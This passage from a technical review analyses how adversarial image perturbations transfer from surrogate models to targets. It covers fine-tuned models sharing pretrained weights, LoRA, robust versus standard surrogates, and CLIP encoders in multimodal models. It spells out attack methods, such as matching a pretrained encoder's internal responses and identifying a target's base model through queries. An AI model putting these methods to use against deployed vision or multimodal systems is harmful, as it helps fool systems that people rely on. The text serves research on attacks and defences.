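The least accurate model is a better surrogate than both standard models by more than 15 points, so accuracy alone doesn't rank the surrogates correctly. The two standard models differ by almost 4 points in accuracy but transfer almost equally well. Of the two SAM models, the more accurate one transfers somewhat better. The models in each pair also differ in patch size, so even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of accuracy.

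*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports experiments that removed groups of models from an ensemble of surrogates. Removing one architecture family usually weakened transfer to the other. Removing the standard models had little effect on transfer to adversarially trained targets, and vice versa. Different architecture families therefore seem to share more weaknesses than models with different types of training do, which is another reason to check the training recipe first.

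Using the same training recipe for every network doesn't make a comparison of sizes entirely fair. If transfer from a larger network peaks at a different epoch than transfer from a smaller one, comparing final weights mixes the effect of size with that of training length. A better test would train several widths and depths of one architecture on the same data, with several random seeds for each, and compare the networks at the epochs where they transfer best as well as at their last. It would also include both small and large targets, in case the best source size depends on the target's size.

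## Shared training data and shared pretrained weights

Developers with little data rarely train a network from scratch. They download a public model pretrained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own task (fine-tuning). An attacker can often download the same model and use it as the surrogate. The target's weights then derive from the surrogate's, so the two models share more than an architecture or a training recipe. The table lists four degrees of relatedness between models, from the most distant to the closest.

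| Kinship | What the surrogate and target have in common | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, separate data | Patterns typical of that kind of image | All weights, and the chance features of each training set |
| Same task, overlapping data | The same patterns, plus chance features and labelling mistakes in the shared images | All weights |
| Same pretrained weights, fine-tuned separately | A starting point that the early layers tend to stay close to | Mainly the later layers, and often the classes |
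| Identical frozen encoder | Every internal response up to the encoder's output | Only the layers after the encoder |

### Separate and overlapping data

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples transferred even between networks trained on separate images, and inferred that a network's blind spots are connected to the data distribution. Demontis and colleagues also trained their surrogates on separate images, and these did almost as well with only a fifth of the data. But telling two digits apart is a simple task, and an ImageNet surrogate may need a much larger share.

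These experiments show that transfer doesn't require overlapping data, but they don't measure how much overlap affects it. Overlap could increase transfer because two networks trained on the same mislabelled images might memorize the same mistakes. One could measure the effect by comparing a surrogate trained on the target's own images with one trained on the same number of fresh images.

Adversarial examples can transfer even when the surrogate and target share no classes. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) split ImageNet into two sets of classes and trained the surrogates on one and the targets on the other. To make a target classify an image as "large vehicle", a class the surrogate lacks, the attacker imitates a related class that the surrogate has, such as "train". The table gives success rates in per cent,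 averaged over six target architectures. FDA attacks the surrogate's inner features, and TMIM is a baseline attack.

| Class wanted from the target | Class imitated on the surrogate | TMIM, wanted class | FDA, wanted class | FDA, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Train | 8.1 | 44.8 | 60.8 |
| Spider | Beetle | 5.0 | 27.8 | 50.7 |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 3.0 | 6.3 | 48.0 |

Imitating a boat instead of a train lowers FDA's targeted success from 44.8% to 6.3%, but its overall error rate falls only from 60.8% to 48.0%. The distance between the classes evidently matters far more for targeted success than for overall error.

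Shared data doesn't guarantee transfer either. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell two handwritten digits apart, and single-step adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in the data to carry a signal that only the quadratic model could use. Both models were still easy to fool, but with different perturbations, and fooling both at once meant adding the two together.

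The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) ranks transfer as easiest between networks with different training data, harder between different architectures, and hardest between different tasks. Shared pretrained weights can change this order by making transfer between tasks easy.

### Why a perturbation can survive fine-tuning

Suppose the public model has $N$ layers. The developer copies the first $N-1$, adds a new last layer for their own classes, freezes the first $K$ layers and trains the rest. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, designed an attack for this situation. Let $T_K(x)$ be the public model's response to image $x$ at layer $K$, and let $x_t$ be a picture from the class the attacker wants. The attacker solves

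$$\min_{x'}\;\|T_K(x')-T_K(x_t)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x)<P$$

where $d$ is DSSIM, a measure of visible change that is 0 for identical images, and $P$ is the attack budget. The attack works as follows:

1. Run $x_t$ through the public model and record the response at layer $K$.
2. Alter $x$, within the budget, until its response at layer $K$ is close to the recorded one.
3. Send the altered image $x'$ to the target. Its first $K$ layers are copies, so they respond to $x'$ almost as they would to $x_t$.
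4. The later layers receive only this response, so they should give $x'$ the same label as $x_t$, whatever they learned in fine-tuning.

If the developer also retrained the early layers, the target computes a slightly different response $T'_K$. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\|T'_K(x')-T'_K(x_t)\|\le\|T_K(x')-T_K(x_t)\|+\|T'_K(x')-T_K(x')\|+\|T'_K(x_t)-T_K(x_t)\|$$

The first term on the right is the attacker's matching error. The other two measure how far fine-tuning moved the response to each image, and both are zero for a frozen encoder. If all three are small, the attack should still work. It can also work after larger changes if fine-tuning moves both responses the same way.

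Fine-tuning usually changes a model's early layers little. Ban and Dong, in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), compared the weights of two ResNets and a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning and found that later layers changed more. They suggest that early layers detect edges and textures, which all photographs contain, so these layers need little change for a new task.

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) compared the internal responses of pretrained and fine-tuned vision transformers. At layer 8, the two models' responses were more similar for adversarial images than for clean ones. The paper concludes that fine-tuning preserves the weakness. The similarity could also rise because a perturbation produces one very large activation that dominates both responses, but that would still mean the perturbation's effect survived fine-tuning.

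An attacker can do without a picture of the wanted class. Rezaei and Liu, in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2020), assume an attacker who has only the pretrained model, and they exploit the softmax layer, which turns the target's class scores into probabilities. If $h_i$ is the encoder's $i$-th output and $w_{ji}$ the new layer's weight from that output to class $j$, the score is

$$z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}h_i+b_j$$

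where $b_j$ is a constant. If the attacker makes one $h_i$ very large and keeps the others near zero, the class with the largest weight on that output wins, usually with high confidence. The attacker can't tell in advance which class that will be, but can try one output after another.

*Headless Horseman* (2020) also describes an attack that does not use the target's classification layer. A version that uses no information about the target's labels lowered the accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 by over 40%.

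### How many layers the developer retrains

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested their attack on four target models. For each model, they used 1,000 random pairs of images, all of which the model classified correctly before the attack. For untargeted attacks, they tried five target images per original image and kept the closest match.

| Target's task | Pretrained model | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
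|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | VGG-Face, trained on other faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 people's irises | VGG16, trained on ImageNet | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | VGG16, trained on ImageNet | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ResNet50, trained on ImageNet | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Targeted success falls from over 90% with one retrained layer to 1.1% with every layer retrained. The tasks, the attack budgets and one of the architectures also differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of the number of retrained layers. The iris model is also very sensitive to noise, and almost any perturbation fooled it when any wrong label counted as a success.

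Attacking different layers of the same target gives better evidence. The traffic-sign model kept its first ten layers frozen during fine-tuning, and attacks succeeded most often at layer 10. Fine-tuning had changed the deeper layers, so matching the public model's response there was less useful. The shallower layers hadn't changed, but their responses represent lines and edges, which are hard to imitate without visibly changing the image. On the face model, targeted success was above 88% from layer 13 upwards and 1.2% at layer 10 and below.

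How different the two tasks are seems to matter mainly because it affects how much the developer retrains. Irises look nothing like ImageNet photographs, yet the attack on the iris model succeeded as often as the attack on the face model, because both models had frozen encoders. With traffic signs, the target would have been only 62.5% accurate if everything but the last layer had been frozen, so the developer had a strong reason to retrain more of the model.

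Transfer also depends on how the attacker uses the public model. When Wang, Yao and colleagues attacked the public model's class predictions with a standard method, fewer than 0.3% of the examples fooled any of the four targets. They attribute this to the new classification layer, but examples from methods like this one, which look for the smallest successful change, tend to transfer poorly anyway.

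### Disrupting the first layer

Ban and Dong got much better results against fully fine-tuned models. For each pretrained network, they made a single perturbation that strengthens the activations in its lowest layers on any image. The perturbation changes each colour value by at most 0.05, about 13/255. They added it to test images from ten downstream tasks, including cars, pets, food and house numbers. The fine-tuned models' average error rate was 72.2% for a ResNet101, 77.8% for a ResNet50 and 95.3% for a vision transformer. These rates include images that the models would have misclassified without the perturbation.

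An attack that does worse than another on the surrogate's own task can do better on models fine-tuned from that surrogate. Against the pretrained ResNet101 on ImageNet, the basic first-layer attack reached 37.4%, while a conventional universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), built from class predictions, reached 88.1%. On the ten fine-tuned tasks, the first-layer attack reached 66.9% and UAP reached 43.9%.

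Ban and Dong found that attacking lower layers worked best, whereas Wang, Yao and colleagues found shallow layers almost useless. The difference may come from their goals. Ban and Dong tried to increase activation in the early layers, which is enough for an untargeted attack. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried to make the layers respond as they would to another picture, which in early layers requires putting that picture's edges in the right places. The best layer may also depend on the pretraining method. *Downstream Transfer Attack* suggests that models pretrained with labels are more vulnerable in their middle and deep layers, and newer self-supervised models in their shallow layers. But the paper attacked layer 8 of DINO, which is self-supervised.

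The type of task doesn't explain much of the variation in Ban and Dong's results. With the ResNet101, the error rate was 95.0% on pets but only 11.4% on house numbers and 14.6% on CIFAR-10. With the vision transformer, the error rate was 89.6% on house numbers and 99.4% on CIFAR-10.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Many developers now adapt large models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights $W$ in place and learns a small correction:

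$$W'=W+BA$$

$A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. In a layer with 768 inputs and outputs and $r=8$, the correction has 12,288 adjustable weights, about 2% of the 589,824 in $W$. It doesn't change the layer's output for any input perpendicular to the eight rows of $A$.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on three encoders pretrained without labels. The researchers fine-tuned each encoder for ImageNet classification and made adversarial examples on the public encoder, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One attack pushes the encoder's output away from its original value, and the other attacks a classifier trained on top of the encoder. They then measured the fine-tuned models' accuracy on adversarial images from ten ImageNet classes, where lower accuracy means better transfer.

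| Attack | Encoder | Frozen encoder | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| Encoder output | MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| Encoder output | MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| Classifier | DINOv2 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| Classifier | MAE | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| Classifier | MSN | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

LoRA gives almost no protection, with accuracy under attack between 5.0% and 15.6%, compared with at least 75.7% after full fine-tuning. Unlike in Wang, Yao and colleagues' test, attacking a classifier worked well here, probably because the classifier and the target had the same classes.

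A single perturbation can also break several tasks that share a frozen encoder. Pulfer and colleagues trained separate heads for classification and for outlining objects on the smallest DINOv2 encoder. An attack on the encoder's output lowered classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and the outlining score from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack built for the outlining head alone still lowered classification accuracy to 40.6%. Multimodal systems that contain such an encoder have the same weakness.

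Shared weights seem to matter more for transfer than shared data. Pulfer and colleagues also tested transfer between separately pretrained encoders, nearly all of which were trained on ImageNet. Transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern, though it was more likely between encoders of different sizes with the same pretraining method.

Pulfer and colleagues' results still conflict with Ban and Dong's for a fully fine-tuned vision transformer pretrained with MAE, a form of masked image modelling. Pulfer and colleagues' attack on the encoder left the model 87.3% accurate, while Ban and Dong's left it less than 5% accurate on average. The attack budget probably explains part of the gap. Pulfer and colleagues held the root-mean-square change to about 2.6 levels out of 255, and Ban and Dong allowed up to five times as much. They also attacked different layers. Pulfer and colleagues disrupted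 the encoder's final output, which fine-tuning changes most, while Ban and Dong disrupted the first layers, which it changes least. Running the first-layer attack at the smaller budget would show which difference matters more.

### Models derived from Segment Anything

Segment Anything (SAM, unrelated to sharpness-aware minimization) is a public model that outlines whatever object a user points to, and developers have built many variants of it. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) made adversarial examples on the version with a ViT-B encoder and tested them on four families of variants. Most variants segmented worse as the attack grew stronger, but MobileSAM was more resistant than others. The smaller FastSAM model scored between 21.42 and 40.06 for overlap with the correct outline, depending on the attack settings.

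The variants differ in how closely they are related to the original SAM. HQ-SAM keeps SAM's weights and adds small new parts, MobileSAM has a smaller encoder trained to imitate SAM's, and FastSAM is a convolutional network. The paper attributes HQ-SAM's results to its similar architecture, but the shared weights could explain them just as well.

There is less evidence about models fine-tuned from Segment Anything for other kinds of images. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) notes that earlier attacks target the encoder because it is the part that other models most often inherit, but that researchers had barely tested whether those attacks transfer to these fine-tuned models. It also says that attacks often weaken when the new images differ a lot from the original ones.

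### What protects a fine-tuned model, and the cost

*Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) argues that changing the encoder considerably would be the most effective protection against attacks of this kind. Wang, Yao and colleagues' accuracy figures show that whether a developer can do this without losing too much accuracy depends on the task and the amount of data.

| Task | Only the last layer retrained | Best intermediate depth | All layers retrained |
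|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.55% | 98.00% | 75.85% |
| Irises | 88.27% | 88.22% | 81.72% |
| Traffic signs | 62.51% | 96.16% | 94.39% |
| Flowers | 43.63% | 92.45% | 95.59% |

Retraining every layer is the safest choice and also the most accurate for flowers, but for faces it lowers accuracy by almost 23 points. The loss is greater with less training data. When Wang, Yao and colleagues cut the face dataset from 90 to 50 images per person, freezing two fewer layers lowered accuracy to 19.1%, compared with 97.69% when they retrained only the last layer.

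Fine-tuning every layer doesn't reliably protect a model either. *Renofeation* (2020) reports that an attack designed for models with only the last layer retrained also fooled fully fine-tuned ones. Models trained from random weights resisted the attack much better but were often much less accurate. The paper therefore proposes training a new network from random weights to imitate a noisy version of the pretrained model's features. Wang, Yao and colleagues propose a defence that keeps the target's internal responses different from the public model's, and they report that it stops their attack.

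Fine-tuning for longer may even make a model more vulnerable to perturbed images. Ban and Dong tracked a model during fine-tuning on STL10, a ten-class object dataset. After epoch 5, it classified 95.38% of clean images and 55.02% of perturbed ones correctly. By epoch 19, clean accuracy had risen by 1.63 points, but accuracy on perturbed images had fallen to 28.96%. A higher learning rate should move the early layers farther from the public weights. This comparison varied only the number of epochs, but it gives reason to doubt that larger changes always make a model safer.

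Keeping the choice of pretrained model secret doesn't help much if the attacker can send a few queries. For each candidate model, Wang, Yao and colleagues made images that produce near-zero outputs in its second-to-last layer. If the target keeps that model's layers frozen, its scores for these images come only from the constants in its last layer, which are nearly equal for all classes. They measured how even the scores were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal. Across seven targets, it stayed below 0.058 for the right candidate and above 0.443 for every wrong one. The method failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, whose developers had retrained more layers, so it works on the targets that are easiest to attack.

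## Transfer between adversarially trained and standard models

Adversarial training protects a model against direct attack, but an attacker can also download a robust model and use it as a surrogate. The surrogate and the target can each be standard or robust, which gives four pairings. Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget makes a surrogate's examples more likely to fool standard targets, but too large a budget makes them less likely to. Results vary widely even within one pairing. In two experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, PGD examples from robust surrogates fooled standard targets 5.6% and 78.5% of the time.

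### Why the pairings should differ

The earlier example with an animal's ears and a faint tint gives a rough idea of what to expect. The standard classifier gave the tint 40 times as much weight as the ears, and a strongly robust one weighted them about equally. Take the average image of a class, $\mu=(1,\,0.1)$, and suppose the attacker moves it against the surrogate's weights $w_s$. A target with weights $w_t$ changes its answer once the perturbation reaches the length

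$$r=\frac{\|w_s\|_2\,(w_t\cdot\mu)}{w_s\cdot w_t}$$

| Surrogate | Target | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.12 |
| Robust | Standard | 0.17 |
| Robust | Robust | 0.78 |
| Standard | Robust | 1.07 |

The gradients of the standard and robust classifiers have a cosine similarity of 0.72, which is the same in both directions. Yet transferring an attack from the standard to the robust classifier takes a perturbation six times as long as the reverse, because the tint barely affects the robust target. With an attack budget of 0.5, both surrogates fool the standard target and neither fools the robust one. With a budget of 0.9, only the robust surrogate fools the robust target.

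In this example all standard models are identical, so a standard surrogate is always the best choice against a standard target. Real standard networks also have weaknesses that other networks don't share. A robust surrogate has fewer of these and a smoother loss, so its adversarial examples could transfer better to standard targets if the perturbation budget is large enough to reverse the features the surrogate relies on.

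### Robust surrogates at 16/255

Awad and colleagues tested transfer on ImageNet for all four source-target pairings of standard and adversarially trained models. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and took the standard versions from TensorFlow's public library. They used free adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 2/255. This method saves compute by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

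The transfer tests used adversarial examples made from 2,000 images on four small surrogate architectures (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and tried on eight larger ones. The attack was momentum integrated gradients, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. It averages the surrogate's gradients over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, multiplies the result by the pixel values and adds momentum.

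They report the target's accuracy under attack, so inputs that the target misclassifies even without an attack count as successes for the attacker. The table also includes the average clean accuracy of the same targets.

| Surrogate | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45.4 | 58% |
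| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51.2 | 80% |

Awad and colleagues emphasize the 13.2% and conclude that robust models are especially good at attacking each other, but the robust targets started with accuracy 14 points lower than the standard targets. Examples from robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target by about 51 or 52 points, although this is a larger share of the robust targets' accuracy. The choice of surrogate matters far more against robust targets, where switching from a standard to a robust surrogate more than triples the loss.

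These targets were robust only to small perturbations. Direct PGD at 5/255 reduced the 36 robust models to between 2.8% and 12.8% accuracy, so they must have had very little protection left at the attack budget of 16/255, which was eight times the training budget. Perturbations of that size could easily have fooled these targets if they had pointed in the right direction, so the standard surrogates' weak result suggests that theirs did not.

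The robust surrogate did better against standard targets in 27 of the 32 pairs. In four of the five exceptions, the surrogate and target are closely related. Examples from the standard DenseNet121 left a standard DenseNet201 with 8.5% accuracy, while those from the robust DenseNet121 left it with 12.0%. The standard surrogate also did better from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 and from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. Related standard networks probably share many fragile features, which a robust surrogate no longer uses.

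Architecture still matters when both models are robust. Robust convolutional targets had 9.0% accuracy on examples from the robust convolutional surrogates and 23.8% on those from the robust ViT-Tiny. The robust ViT-Base had 19.3% accuracy on examples from the convolutional surrogates and 6.9% on those from ViT-Tiny.

Some of the agreement among the robust models may come from their shared training recipe. Awad and colleagues trained all the robust convolutional networks with the same optimizer and no data augmentation, whereas the public weights for the standard models come from various recipes. They trained the robust transformers with a different recipe, which could account for some of the gap between architectures. Training standard versions with the same recipes would show how much of the effect comes from adversarial training itself.

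### Robust models at 4/255

Wang, Zheng and colleagues used four robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that tests ImageNet models with an attack budget of 4/255. At that budget, PGD examples from a standard ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and examples from the robust model fooled the standard one on 5.6%. Six attacks designed for transfer did little better, with rates of 0.6% to 2.2% from standard to robust and 1.4% to 6.4% from robust to standard. A shared architecture evidently doesn't guarantee transfer when the training differs this much.

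PGD also transferred poorly between the robust models, with an average success rate of 5.8%. This seems to contradict Awad and colleagues' result, but even a direct attack on these targets usually fails at 4/255. To allow for this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target:

$$\text{normalized rate}=\frac{\text{transfer success}}{\text{direct-attack success on the target}}$$

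The table shows PGD success in per cent, with the normalized rate in brackets.

| Robust surrogate | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-B | Robust ViT-B | Robust Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 (direct) | 1.4 (10%) | 8.4 (20%) | 3.6 (11%) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 (21%) | 14.2 (direct) | 7.4 (18%) | 5.0 (15%) |
| ViT-B | 7.4 (23%) | 1.6 (11%) | 42.0 (direct) | 5.4 (17%) |
| Swin-B | 7.0 (22%) | 2.2 (15%) | 13.6 (32%) | 32.4 (direct) |

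The normalized rate, which is transfer success divided by the success of a direct attack on the target, is 32% (13.6/42.0) from robust Swin-B to robust ViT-B and 1% (0.4/32.2) from the standard ResNet-50 to the robust one. It averages 18% over the twelve robust pairs. A robust surrogate therefore achieves a substantial part of what a direct attack could, while a standard one achieves almost nothing. In absolute terms, both rarely succeed.

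In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked a robust Swin-L at 4/255, using a standard and a robust WideResNet-101-2 (a ResNet with more filters per layer) as surrogates. With GHOST, an attack that modifies the surrogate's skip connections, the success rate was 0.5% with the standard surrogate and 8.2% with the robust one. AutoAttack fooled the Swin-L directly on 26.0% of images, so the normalized rates are about 2% and 31%, very close to those in Wang, Zheng and colleagues' two examples.

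The normalized rate depends on the strength of the direct attack in its denominator. If that attack succeeded on every image where the target can be fooled, the rate would be the share of those images on which transfer also succeeds. A weaker direct attack makes the rate too high. For example, the transfer attack OPS succeeded on 13.8% of images from robust Swin-B to robust ViT-B, almost the same as PGD. But OPS fooled ViT-B directly on only 17.4%, so dividing by its own direct success rate would give 79% instead of 32%. Normalized rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the direct attacks are about equally strong.

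A target that combines robust and standard models can lose some of its protection against standard surrogates. Djilani and colleagues tested a model that ranked second on RobustBench and combined a robust Swin-L with a standard ConvNeXt. Against several transfer attacks, it did worse than much older models with plain adversarial training. They suggest that the standard component makes it vulnerable because the surrogates were also standard.

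### Why results on standard targets disagree

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* covers more target models than the other experiments, with 78 on CIFAR-10 and 85 on ImageNet. It reports averages over nine attacks, and the figures below for its robust surrogates come from the model that ranked in the middle for robustness. The table gives percentage points of accuracy lost for this study and for Awad and colleagues, and the percentage of images on which PGD fooled the target model for Wang, Zheng and colleagues.

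| Experiment | Attack budget | Standard to standard | Standard to robust | Robust to standard | Robust to robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 45.4 | 16.2 | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 6.2 | not reported | 78.5 | 37.2 |
| Transparency study, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.4 | 2.5 | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
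| Transparency study, ImageNet | 4/255 | 33.2 | 1.7 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

In every available comparison, adversarial examples transfer better to robust targets from robust surrogates than from standard ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, where matching the surrogate to a slightly robust target raised the success rate by 47 points. The transparency study found a much smaller gain, probably because its robust targets had much stronger defences.

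The attack budget explains much of the variation for robust targets. Awad and colleagues attacked with eight times the training budget, and the robust targets lost 80% of their accuracy. For Wang, Zheng and colleagues' models, robust surrogates succeeded 5.8% of the time at the RobustBench test budget and 37.2% of the time at 16/255, which is four times that budget. Dividing by the success rate of direct attacks narrows the gap, to 18% and 43%, but doesn't close it. A larger budget therefore makes these targets easier to fool directly and also lets transfer attacks achieve more of what a direct attack can.

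Experiments give conflicting results on whether robust or standard surrogates work better against standard targets. Robust surrogates do slightly better in Awad and colleagues' tests and much worse in the transparency study. Djilani and colleagues also found them much worse at 4/255. Against a standard ResNet50, switching from the robust to the standard WideResNet raised success by 35 points on average, although two of the attacks in that average also query the target.

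The attack budget probably matters here too. On Alibaba's commercial service, Zhang and colleagues' surrogate with a large training budget beat the standard surrogate at an attack budget of 16/255 but not at 8/255, though this comparison covers only one pair of surrogates.

Similarity between the surrogate and target could explain some of the remaining differences in results. Djilani and colleagues attacked one ResNet with another, and the exceptions in Awad and colleagues' results suggest that this favors the standard surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 to attack ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, which are much less similar to it. They also used plain PGD, whereas the other groups mostly used attacks designed for transfer, which help standard surrogates a great deal.

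The 78.5% remains hard to interpret. It comes from a robust Swin-B, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues don't report PGD results from a standard Swin-B. One of the four targets was also a standard Swin-B, which the examples fooled 95.6% of the time. The average over the other three is 72.8%. Visible damage to the images may also contribute, since perturbations that fool a robust model tend to change what people see. None of these experiments used a robust surrogate to push targets toward a chosen wrong label, which would have helped separate the effect of damage from that of shared weaknesses.

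One attack, LGV, makes robust surrogates almost as good as standard ones against standard targets, even at small perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, LGV from the most robust surrogate in the transparency study reduced standard targets' accuracy by 89.5 points, compared with 92.5 points from standard surrogates. No other attack from that surrogate reduced it by more than 27 points. Djilani and colleagues found similar results on ImageNet, where LGV's success rate was 81.3% from the robust surrogate and 87.4% from the standard one. Both groups suspect that LGV's extra training at a high learning rate removes some of the surrogate's robustness, which would mean that the surrogate quickly relearns the fragile features that standard targets use. LGV also lost most of its advantage against robust targets, which supports this explanation.

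An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust has to weigh a large gain against a small one. With VNI-FGSM, a variance-tuning attack, a standard surrogate in the transparency study caused 55.7 points more error than a robust one on standard CIFAR-10 targets, but 13.8 points less on robust targets. If $p$ is the probability that the target is standard, the standard surrogate is the better choice when

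$$55.7\,p>13.8\,(1-p),\quad\text{so}\quad p>0.20$$

The corresponding threshold on ImageNet is 0.22. An attacker limited to these budgets should therefore use a robust surrogate only if the target is very likely to be robust. Keeping the defence secret helps the defender only slightly. In the study's game-theoretic analysis, disclosing whether a model is defended raises the attacker's expected success by an estimated 1.04 percentage points at most.

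### Do robust models share sensitive regions?

Awad et al. and Wang, Zheng et al. both argue that robust models become sensitive to the same meaningful parts of an image. An attack on one robust model would then damage the features that the others use.

Awad and colleagues base this on attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. For a photo of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet121 relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied mainly on feather texture and patches of background. A few illustrative images don't establish how often this difference occurs or whether it predicts transfer. One could outline the objects in many photos and measure how much of each model's attribution falls inside the outlines.

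Wang, Zheng and colleagues do measure something. Their adversarial sensitivity maps reduce the input gradient $G$ to three values at each position $i$:

$$\ell_i=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } G_i>\tau\\ -1 & \text{if } G_i<-\tau\\ \phantom{+}0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with a threshold $\tau$ of $10^{-5}$. They then compute the cosine similarity between two models' maps and average it over 100 images. It was close to zero whenever at least one of the two models was standard, and consistently positive between robust models.

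This measure doesn't isolate shared regions, because it also depends on the signs. If two maps have $n_s$ and $n_t$ non-zero positions, and their signs agree at $a$ positions and disagree at $d$, the cosine is

$$\frac{a-d}{\sqrt{n_s\,n_t}}$$

Suppose each map has 10,000 non-zero positions, 6,000 of them in common. If the signs agree at 4,000 of these and disagree at 2,000, the cosine is 0.2. If they agree at 3,000 and disagree at 3,000, the cosine is zero, even though the two models are sensitive in the same places as before. Standard models could therefore share sensitive regions and still have a cosine of zero. Repeating the calculation without the signs would test the claim about regions directly.

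The fixed threshold is another weakness, because the number of positions that count as sensitive depends on the scale of the loss, as raw curvature does.

The narrower claim that robust models have similar gradients has better support. Djilani and colleagues compared full gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that robust targets were better aligned with robust surrogates than with standard ones, even when their architectures and sizes were very different. The similarity may come from any training that makes a model less sensitive to its input, since Zhang and colleagues found that models with input penalties also align well with adversarially trained ones. These results don't show that the shared gradients lie on meaningful parts of the object.

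Similarity alone also can't explain why transfer is asymmetric. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that robust models are sensitive in a small, compact area where standard models are sensitive too, whereas much of a standard surrogate's perturbation falls where a robust target is insensitive. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that standard models are easier to fool. Between the two ResNet-50s, the success rate from robust to standard was 14 times the rate from standard to robust. After dividing each rate by the success rate of direct attacks on the target, the ratio was still about 4.5, so the target's vulnerability probably isn't the only cause.

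At 16/255, ranking targets by the similarity of their sensitivity maps to the source's gives the wrong order. The robust Swin-B's map has almost no similarity to those of standard models, yet its examples fooled standard targets 78.5% of the time and the other robust targets only 36.4%. Normalizing by direct PGD's success rate doesn't reverse the order. Direct PGD fools standard models nearly every time, so their rate barely changes, while the rate for the robust targets rises to 43%. Like gradient similarity, the maps describe only the start of the attack's path.

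The transparency study did not find that more robust surrogates transfer better to robust targets, as would be expected if models converged on the same features as they became more robust. However, its ten surrogates were too few to rule out a moderate effect. The best surrogate depended on the attack. With VNI-FGSM, the median surrogate lowered robust targets' accuracy more than the least robust one did (17.2 versus 10.3 points), while with LGV the least robust surrogate lowered it more (9.3 versus 6.4). A very robust surrogate might share more features with the target and still produce weaker examples, because the surrogate itself is harder to fool. Comparing surrogates only on images where the attack fooled all of them would help separate these two effects.

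## Large pretrained encoders as surrogates for multimodal models

Multimodal models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o can respond in text to questions about images. Many multimodal models contain a pretrained image encoder that anyone can download, so an attacker may have the target's encoder or a closely related one, as with fine-tuned classifiers. The usual surrogates are encoders trained with CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a method OpenAI introduced in 2021. Many groups have since trained their own CLIP encoders.

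### How CLIP learns and how a language model uses it

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures and captions from the web. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and both kinds of vector have the same length. For a batch of $b$ pairs with image vectors $u_i$ and caption vectors $v_i$, training minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{2b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\left[\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_k)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_k,v_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

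where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a number that the model also learns. The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. If $\tau$ is 0.01, a caption with a cosine of 0.30 to the image gets about 150 times the probability of one with a cosine of 0.25, so a small shift in the image's vector can change which caption wins.

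The trained model can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption closest to the image.

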